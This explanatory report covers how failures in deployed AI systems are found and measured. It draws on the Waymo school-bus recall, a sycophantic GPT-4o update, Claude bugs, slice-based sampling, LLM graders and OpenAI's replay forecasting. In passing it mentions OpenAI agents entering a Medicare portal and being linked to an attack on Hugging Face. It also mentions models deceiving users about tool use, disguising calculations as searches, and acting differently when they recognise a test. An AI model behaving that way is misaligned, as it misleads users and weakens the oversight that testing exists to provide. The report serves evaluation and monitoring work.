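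*School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025) shows that on November 24 the regulator asked Waymo whether it had stopped operating at those hours, whether it had fixed the software, and whether it planned a recall. On December 2 the company decided to recall 3,067 vehicles, which already had the fix. It refused to suspend its service during school travel hours. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reports Waymo's view that the updated cars did better than human drivers around school buses.

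The violations continued after every car had the new software. By late January, Austin had about two dozen violations, at least four of them since the update, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't punish companies, then opened a separate inquiry.

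One of those later cases had a different cause. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out, but nobody was hit. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) notes that five other vehicles also passed the bus.

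The recall had corrected a fault in how the car judged whether it was blocking a bus, but it couldn't prevent a mistake by the person the car asked for help. Waymo could therefore have tested its correction thoroughly, found that it worked, and still had cars driving past school buses. Anyone who only counted violations would have seen the same failure continuing, even though the cause was different.

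*Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo met the Austin district in December, after the correction, about collecting data on different light patterns and conditions around school buses. This suggests the company still wanted more examples of the situation.

On November 9, 2026, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the recall had solved the problem. It said most of the incidents happened after the correction, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with Austin's figures up to January, which show that 19 of about 24 violations happened before the installation finished. The regulator must also be counting later incidents or incidents in other places, or leaving out some of the earlier ones.

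Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). This is some evidence of improvement, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and acts on it. The first correction didn't stop every violation, though it may have fixed the fault it was meant to fix.

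Checking Waymo's claim to be safer than human drivers around school buses requires knowing how often each met a stopped bus, and these documents don't give those figures. At 1.5 violations a week, Waymo cars would commit 54 in a 36-week school year in Austin. The company's safety chief mentioned more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers there, a number the district says it has since reduced. If human drivers met stopped buses more than about 185 times as often as Waymo cars did, the Waymo cars broke the law at a higher rate. A lower human total would reduce that threshold and make Waymo's claim harder to support.

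NHTSA, the regulator, requested part of this information in a letter dated December 3, 2025, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). It asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus and how Waymo had first learned of each incident. Waymo has said that its cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week, but that figure is nationwide and can't be compared with violations in Austin alone.

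### Two incidents that OpenAI recognised late

Developers can be slow to recognise their own systems' actions, as two 2026 incidents involving OpenAI agents show. In one, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed an attack on July 16, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents on July 20.

The other incident took much longer to discover. On June 18, OpenAI agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI learned of it in August, at least six weeks later.

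### Missing a failure and missing a warning

Better tests would have helped more in some of these cases than in others. Epic's first model did badly in some hospitals, and testing it on local records could have revealed this before doctors relied on it. Anthropic ran many tests in 2025, but they weren't sensitive enough or didn't run in the right place.

OpenAI released the GPT-4o update without a test for sycophancy, but also despite a warning from experts. A better test might have changed that decision by putting a number on their doubts. But unless someone had the authority to stop the release, OpenAI might have weighed the result against positive user feedback and still gone ahead.

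Some responses were slow for a different reason: Anthropic and the Austin district had evidence of a failure before they recognised the pattern. Anthropic received complaints for about three weeks before it opened an investigation, because it couldn't distinguish them from ordinary noise. Austin's cameras were already recording violations, but the district reviewed the footage only after hearing about Atlanta.

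Waymo had received a clear warning in the district's letter when it refused to suspend its service in November 2025, but it disagreed about how much risk remained. It could point to a correction that had just reached every car and to the absence of collisions. The later violations strengthen the district's argument, although Waymo couldn't have known about them at the time.

### The failures nobody has found

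These cases are public because somebody found them, so they can't show how often failures stay hidden. Suppose 100 models in use each have a serious failure, and outsiders find 80% of the ten failures that are easy to notice and 2% of the 90 that are hard to notice. The public would hear about eight easy cases and about two hard ones. If outsiders found none of the hard cases, the public would hear about eight cases instead of ten, and hardly anyone would notice.

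The known cases are also ones where people outside the company had their own evidence, which is probably missing in many hidden cases. Hospitals had records of who developed sepsis, school buses had cameras, and chatbot users could compare the answers with what they remembered from the week before. The message company's customers have no similar evidence, since each sees only her own messages.

When a developer's tests catch a failure before release, the public usually doesn't hear about it, so a collection of cases like these can't show that outsiders find more failures than developers do. The collection also depends on what companies choose to publish. Anthropic says it doesn't usually share as much technical detail as it did in its 2025 postmortem, and a company that investigated a similar problem but published nothing wouldn't appear here.

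The table compares the cases with enough published detail, including the Claude Code changes of 2026.

| Case | Tests before release | Who noticed first | Time taken | Number affected | What the developer changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's first sepsis model | Many hospitals adopt such tools without local tests | Independent researchers | New version in November 2022 | Widely used in US hospitals; no count of patients harmed | Trained the new version on each hospital's data |
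| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Stored tests and user ratings looked good; some experts had doubts | OpenAI's expert testers, then users | Clear two days after the rollout finished; old version restored from the third | At most 500 million weekly users | Restored the old version; added sycophancy tests; allowed behaviour problems to block a release |
| Claude, August 2025 | Benchmarks, safety tests, hand testing and staged rollouts missed the bugs | Users | About three weeks from the first complaints to an investigation; first fix on September 2 | Up to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour; about 30% of Claude Code users at least once | Fixed the bugs; promised more sensitive tests, run continuously on live systems |
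| Claude Code, spring 2026 | Tests showed slightly worse results from less reasoning | Users | 34 days to reverse the first change | Different groups at different times; no total | Reversed two changes and fixed a bug |
| Waymo, 2025 | Tests of the August release not described; Waymo tested the correction | Disputed: Waymo credits its monitoring, but bus cameras had probably recorded earlier cases | Eight weeks from Waymo's first known case to a full correction; violations continued | 3,067 vehicles recalled; about two dozen violations in Austin by January 2026; no collisions | Changed how cars behave around stopped school buses |

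## What finds failures earlier, and what does it cost?

Anthropic and the Austin school district both had evidence of a failure before they measured it. Once there is evidence, measuring the failure can be quick, and at the message company it could take about a day.

### From one complaint to an error rate

A customer complains that an automatic reply said she could cancel her instalment plan for free, but the company then charged her $25. The support agent forwards the complaint with the original message, the reply and the version of the model that wrote it.

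The engineer looks for similar complaints. She finds 15 that day about the instalment plan, nine of them about cancelling. She writes down the hypothesis that the model often gives wrong answers about cancelling the plan.

Next she defines the slice, which is every message about the plan. A search for "instalment" would miss customers who write about "paying monthly", so an agent reads a few hundred of the messages left out and adds any wording the search missed. The engineer then draws 300 messages at random from the slice, and the agent checks each reply against the terms of the plan. The checking takes five hours at a minute per reply.

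If 15 of the 300 replies are wrong, the error rate is 5%, with a plausible range of about 3% to 8%. Customers send 50,000 messages a day about the plan, so the model is probably sending between 1,400 and 4,100 wrong replies a day. The same labels also test the hypothesis. If 60 of the 300 customers asked about cancelling, and 12 of the 15 wrong replies went to them, the error rate is 20% for questions about cancelling and about 1% for questions about the rest of the plan.

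The engineer finds that the model's instructions don't mention the cancellation fee, and adds it. She saves the 12 failed messages as regression tests, along with some cancellation questions the model had answered correctly, in case the change breaks those. Because replies vary between runs, she runs each test several times.

Passing these tests would show only that the model can handle messages she already knows about, so the agent also labels 60 new replies about cancelling. At the old error rate, the model would get about 12 wrong. If it gets all 60 right, its true error rate is probably below 5%. After that, the agent checks 20 replies a week. If the failure came back at its old rate, a week's sample would have a 99% chance of containing at least one error.

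The labelling takes about six hours, plus 20 minutes a week. The company also has to let staff read messages from customers who never complained, and some of those messages will contain card numbers or medical details. It should remove these details before anyone starts labelling, which takes engineering time and won't work perfectly.

*Machine Learning in Production* (Kästner, 2025) describes an imaginary start-up that transcribes recordings and learns how well its model is doing only when customers complain. One customer sends examples of wrongly transcribed medical diagnoses. Another writes a blog post about unintelligible transcripts of speakers of African American vernacular. Several employees spend most of their time on problems like these, and for every one they fix, they find three more. But each of the two complaints concerns a specific slice of the recordings, so the team could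 sample both slices before deciding which to work on.

### What labels cost without a slice

If nobody had noticed the complaints about the plan, the team would have had to find the change in a random sample of all replies. The plan raised the overall error rate only from 1.0% to 1.2%. In a sample of n replies, the measured error rate has a standard deviation of √(0.01 × 0.99 / n). For the rise of 0.2 points to equal three standard deviations, the team needs:

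n = 9 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.002² ≈ 22,000

Labelling that many replies at a minute each would take about 370 hours. Within the slice, 300 replies would contain about three errors at the old rate of 1% and about 15 at the new rate of 5%. At the old rate, fewer than one in a million such samples would contain 15 or more errors.

The complaints made this saving possible by helping to identify the slice, but the 5% had to come from labels, because nobody knows what share of wrong replies customers report.

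A team can also spread its labels across slices before anyone complains. Suppose the company divides its messages into 20 types and labels 100 replies of each type every week, which takes 33 hours. It investigates any type with five or more errors. If every type has an error rate of 1%, there will be a false alarm about once every 15 weeks. If one type's error rate rises to 5%, the company has a 56% chance of flagging it in the first week and an 81% chance of flagging it within two weeks.

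That takes much less effort than producing 22,000 labels, but it works only if the company gives questions about the plan their own type. If it counts them as billing questions, and they make up a quarter of those, the error rate for billing questions rises only from 1% to 2%.

### Searching a thousand slices

Software can look automatically for slices, or subsets of inputs, on which a model performs badly. It takes a labelled test set in which each input has recorded features, such as language, length and time of day. It then forms slices from combinations of those features, compares the error rate in each slice with the overall rate, and lists the worst slices.

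Every comparison is another chance for a false alarm. *Context-Aware Testing* (Rauba, Seedat and colleagues, 2024) treats slice search as a multiple testing problem, in which someone tests many hypotheses on the same data. If the software tests 1,000 slices and reports any result that chance would produce no more than 5% of the time, it could report about 50 bad slices in a model that has none, and someone would have to review them all.

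The usual remedy is to demand stronger evidence from each slice, but this hides real failures. Take a slice with 100 labelled messages and an error rate of 5%, where the normal rate is 1%. If the team wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm across the whole search, it gets these results:

| Slices tested | Errors needed for an alarm | Chance of catching the bad slice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 74% |
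| 20 | 6 | 38% |
| 1,000 | 8 | 13% |

A team therefore does better by testing a few likely slices than by testing them all. The engineer did this when she used complaints to choose a slice. SMART, a tool by Rauba and colleagues, instead gives a language model a description of the data and the task, and asks which groups the tested model might handle badly and why. It then turns each suggestion into a filter on the data and checks whether the tested model performs differently on that group.

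For example, with one set of patient records, the language model suggested that predictions would be worse for elderly patients and for patients with several illnesses. The data supported the suggestion about age, as accuracy for patients aged 72 and over differed from the average by 19 percentage points. The data didn't support the suggestion about several illnesses, although the reasoning for it sounded just as plausible.

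The researchers tested how many failures SMART misses by simulating data about people who might reoffend and damaging a model's predictions for some of five groups. When they damaged the predictions for one group, SMART found it in all 20 runs, while five existing search methods missed it in 5% to 75% of runs. When they damaged the predictions for three groups, SMART missed 38% of those groups and the other methods missed 68% to 92%.

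This test probably favoured SMART. The features were gender, race, age, income and education, which a language model would probably suggest for almost any data about people. It might be more likely to miss a failure that depended on something less familiar, such as which branch office entered the record.

The language model's biases could also affect which groups it flags. The researchers tested this by replacing some predictions for either Black or white people with random ones. When they replaced 1% of a group's predictions, SMART identified the affected group 78% of the time and the other group about 15% of the time. When they replaced 5% or more, it identified the affected group at least 98% of the time.

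Generating 100 suggestions cost less than $0.50, so labels are by far the larger expense. The method works on tables whose columns have meaningful names, so the message company would first have to record features such as language and topic for every customer message. It should also check any slice the search finds against a fresh random sample from that slice.

### What four people found with Zeno

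Cabrera and colleagues, who interviewed 18 practitioners, also built Zeno, a tool for quickly checking a model on slices, or subsets, of the data. A person still chooses each slice by clicking on charts to filter the data, and Zeno shows the matching examples and the model's score on them. The researchers tried it with four practitioners on models the practitioners had developed or were auditing.

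One participant, who had previously looked only at overall scores, was auditing a breast cancer model that was 80% accurate on 6,635 images. The images came with hardly any other information. On the advice of medical imaging researchers, the participant used existing software to measure dozens of properties of each image, such as its grey levels. The charts then showed that the model did significantly worse on denser tissue, and that many training images contained only background, which had affected the overall score.

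Trying dozens of properties creates the same risk of false alarms as an automatic search. But the finding about dense tissue has some independent support, because human radiologists also find such tissue harder to read.

Another participant, a researcher, investigated bias in Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from written prompts. The researcher had previously tested such systems by hand, one input at a time. Zeno let the researcher search 2 million existing pictures by prompt and see dozens of results at once. Every result for "scientist" showed a man. Prompts containing "girl" tended to produce pictures with somewhat higher scores for sexual content, a difference too small to notice by trying a few prompts.

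The developer of a model that classifies phone screenshots usually checked a few cases they expected to be hard, such as a login screen laid out like a list. After a few seconds of browsing in Zeno, they saw failures they hadn't seen before. The fourth participant, whose model detected which way someone is speaking, gained less. They had already recorded and compared dozens of room arrangements, and Zeno mostly helped them confirm known results faster, such as a sharp drop in accuracy at five metres, and identify possible causes.

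The tool seems to have helped most where people had tested least systematically, though four cases are too few to establish that. Each session lasted an hour, including up to 30 minutes of interview, and nobody spent an equivalent session using their old methods for comparison. All four models were at an early stage, so the study doesn't show whether a team would keep using the tool after release.

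Setting it up took little new code. A team has to write one function that runs the model and one that calculates a score, and the participants could reuse much of what they already had. However, the researchers helped them, and one participant still wanted an easier setup.

Zeno can also store a test for a whole slice, such as a requirement that accuracy stay above 70%. This suits a model better than a test on a single stored message, because that message can pass while the model gets worse on the slice as a whole. Other tools help people write down what they expect of a model. *Context and Participation in Machine Learning* (Suresh, 2023) presents Kaleidoscope, which lets a model's users turn their unwritten sense of good behaviour into explicit tests. The message company's support agents could do this for "urgent", a word they understand but have never defined.

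### Can a language model do the labelling?

A language model can grade thousands of replies in the time an agent takes to grade a few dozen. Its mistakes matter most when failures are rare. Suppose the model catches 90% of bad replies and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. If 100 of 10,000 replies are bad, it flags 90 of them, along with 99 good ones. The measured error rate is then 1.9%, nearly double the true rate of 1%, and more than half of the flagged replies are good.

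The team can correct the rate if it knows how often the grader makes each kind of mistake:

true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

Here the formula gives (0.0189 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.01, which is right. But the grader's catch rate and false alarm rate have to come from human labels, and the false alarm rate is much easier to measure. An agent can find the false alarms by checking all 189 flagged replies, which takes about three hours. The ten bad replies that the grader missed are among the other 9,811, and a random sample of 300 of those has a 74% chance of containing no bad replies.

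Testing the grader takes less work if the team uses replies it already knows are bad, such as the 12 wrong answers about cancelling. Those may be easier to detect than bad replies nobody has found, so the grader could catch a smaller share of the bad replies in live traffic. The team also has to repeat the test whenever it changes the grader or the product, because a grader without information about the instalment plan will approve wrong answers about it.

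OpenAI introduced LASER to reduce grading. It combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick the most useful conversations to evaluate. Any sample picked this way will have a different failure rate from ordinary traffic, so a team has to correct for the difference before estimating how often failures happen in ordinary traffic.

### Running a new version out of sight

A company can use graders and labels to test a new version before customers see its output. In shadow testing, the new version processes live messages alongside the old one, but the company acts only on the old version's answers. The test can't harm a customer, but it roughly doubles the computing cost while it runs.

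Running both versions of the message sorter on the same messages also reduces the number of labels needed to compare them. Where the versions agree, they are both right or both wrong, so the agent needs to label only the messages on which they disagree.

Suppose the two versions disagree on 1% of messages. The agent labels 200 of those messages and finds that the new version is right on 120 and the old one on 80. The difference of 40 is 20% of the 200, so the new version is more accurate by 20% of 1%, or 0.2 percentage points, across all messages. If that is the true difference, 200 labels have about an 80% chance of detecting it. With separate random samples for each version, the team would need about 65,000 labels per version for the same chance.

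Comparing two versions can't expose a failure they share. If both give the same wrong answers to Spanish messages, the team could run a shadow test for a year without finding the problem. The method is also less useful for written replies, since two versions will almost never produce the same words and someone has to judge which differences matter. Nobody learns what the customer would have done after reading the new reply, because she never sees it.

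A staged rollout gives the new version to only a few customers at first. This limits the damage but doesn't make subtle failures easier to find. If a new version makes 20% more errors, releasing it to 1% of users causes 20 extra errors a day, compared with 2,000 if everyone had it. But an engineer relying on complaints could detect an increase of that size only after about 7,500 extra errors, which would take more than a year at 20 a day.

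Complaints are more likely to reveal a failure at this stage if it is severe. If the new version got every question about the instalment plan wrong, the 1% of users who have it would receive 500 wrong replies a day and send about three complaints, compared with the usual fewer than one. To find smaller problems, the team needs to label replies to these users before extending the rollout.

### Replaying last month's conversations

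A team that stores its traffic can test a new version on it without waiting for live messages. OpenAI has tried this on a large scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the approach, which works in four steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off just after a message from the user.
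2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of failure, then have a language model count the known kinds.
4. After release, run the same count on real conversations and compare it with the forecast.

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. Half of the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the later count. If a behaviour occurred ten times in 100,000 replies, a forecast off by a factor of 1.5 would be about seven or 15.

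Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared the replay with a set of difficult prompts that OpenAI already used for testing. When a behaviour's frequency changed by at least half, the replay correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in seven. The difficult prompts' weaker result is unsurprising, since OpenAI had built them from cases its models handled badly. OpenAI notes in the GPT-5.4 system card, its safety report on that model, that error rates on these prompts don't represent average traffic.

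The replay did less well against a forecast that takes much less work, which is to assume that every behaviour will stay as common as it was in the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the replay was closer to the actual rate for 11 of the 20 behaviours but no better overall. It was closer for eight of the 11 behaviours that changed a lot, but that advantage is hard to use before release because the team doesn't yet know which behaviours will change.

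One forecast was far too low. The replay predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator and present this as a search ("calculator hacking") 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the later count was 35.2, 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay and the real system, such as tools that behaved differently, and consider many of these fixable. They froze the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the results but after the model's release, and the forecasts included a change made to the method since the release.

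The same language model graders, with the same instructions, produced both the forecasts and the later counts. Williams and colleagues say OpenAI had validated the graders earlier, but accept that they may be imperfect. If a grader misses half of all cases both before and after release, the forecast can match the count while both are half the true number. The factor of 1.5 therefore shows how well the replay predicts the grader's verdicts, which can differ from the actual failures.

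With replay, a model is also less likely than with made-up prompts to recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones and nearly all traditional evaluations as tests. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users informally trying out the model, so models may recognise a "vibe check" too.

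Agents are harder to replay because they act on the outside world. An unreleased agent with access to live systems could leak or delete something during the test. For 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, the researchers had another language model simulate the tools' responses. At first, a judge mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, close to chance, after the researchers gave the simulator more material, including the original session and a copy of the code.

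Privacy protections and technical limits reduce what the method can find. The researchers removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business customers and temporary chats. For technical reasons, they also left out any conversation with an attached file, so the forecast would miss failures that occur mainly with attached files.

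Outside researchers have no access to such records. When Williams and colleagues used 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still accurate enough to show roughly which failures are common.

The method also can't measure behaviour that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. To find failures that rare, teams still need people who try to provoke them.

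A small team could replay its traffic more cheaply. The message company could rerun 20,000 of last week's messages through a new version of its reply model, grade the replies automatically, and have an agent check a few hundred. This would probably reveal a problem with Spanish. It wouldn't have revealed the wrong answers about the instalment plan before launch, because nobody had asked about the plan yet.

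### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act requires providers to monitor "high-risk" systems, which include some medical devices and hiring software. A model that sorts a company's customer messages probably isn't high-risk, but one that sorts emergency calls would be.

Article 72 of the Act requires these providers to have a monitoring system that "actively collects" and reviews data on how the product performs in use, according to the online guide *EU AI Act · Article 72*. A complaints inbox alone probably wouldn't satisfy that. But the article doesn't specify random samples or a number of labels, so a provider could comply without measuring an error rate for each slice.

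The AI Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026, gives providers more freedom in how they monitor. The European Commission had proposed dropping a mandatory standard monitoring plan, according to a Council of the EU document. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF, 2026) notes that the Commission must now publish guidance on the plan instead.

The duty's start date is less clear. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* says the Omnibus postponed the obligations for high-risk systems until December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and until August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate. But Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists the monitoring and incident-reporting duties as applying to some of those products since August 2, 2026.

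The conflict seems to come from how the Commission drafted the delay. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced Proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* says the proposed delay covered only three sections of Chapter III, and Article 72 is in a later chapter. However, one of those three sections contains the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, so it is hard to say who would have to comply with a monitoring duty that took effect earlier.

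The US Food and Drug Administration's reporting rule for medical devices relies more heavily on complaints, because a manufacturer can report a problem only after somebody has noticed it. The rule doesn't require the manufacturer to count the mistakes in a random sample of the device's outputs, so a company could report every incident it hears about and still not know how often its model is wrong.

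In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), based on three workshops and a review of existing research. Practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on monitoring methods. NIST counts both incident monitoring and field studies as monitoring, so its definition includes collected complaints as well as active measurement. The report describes gaps for further research and doesn't require companies to do either kind of monitoring.
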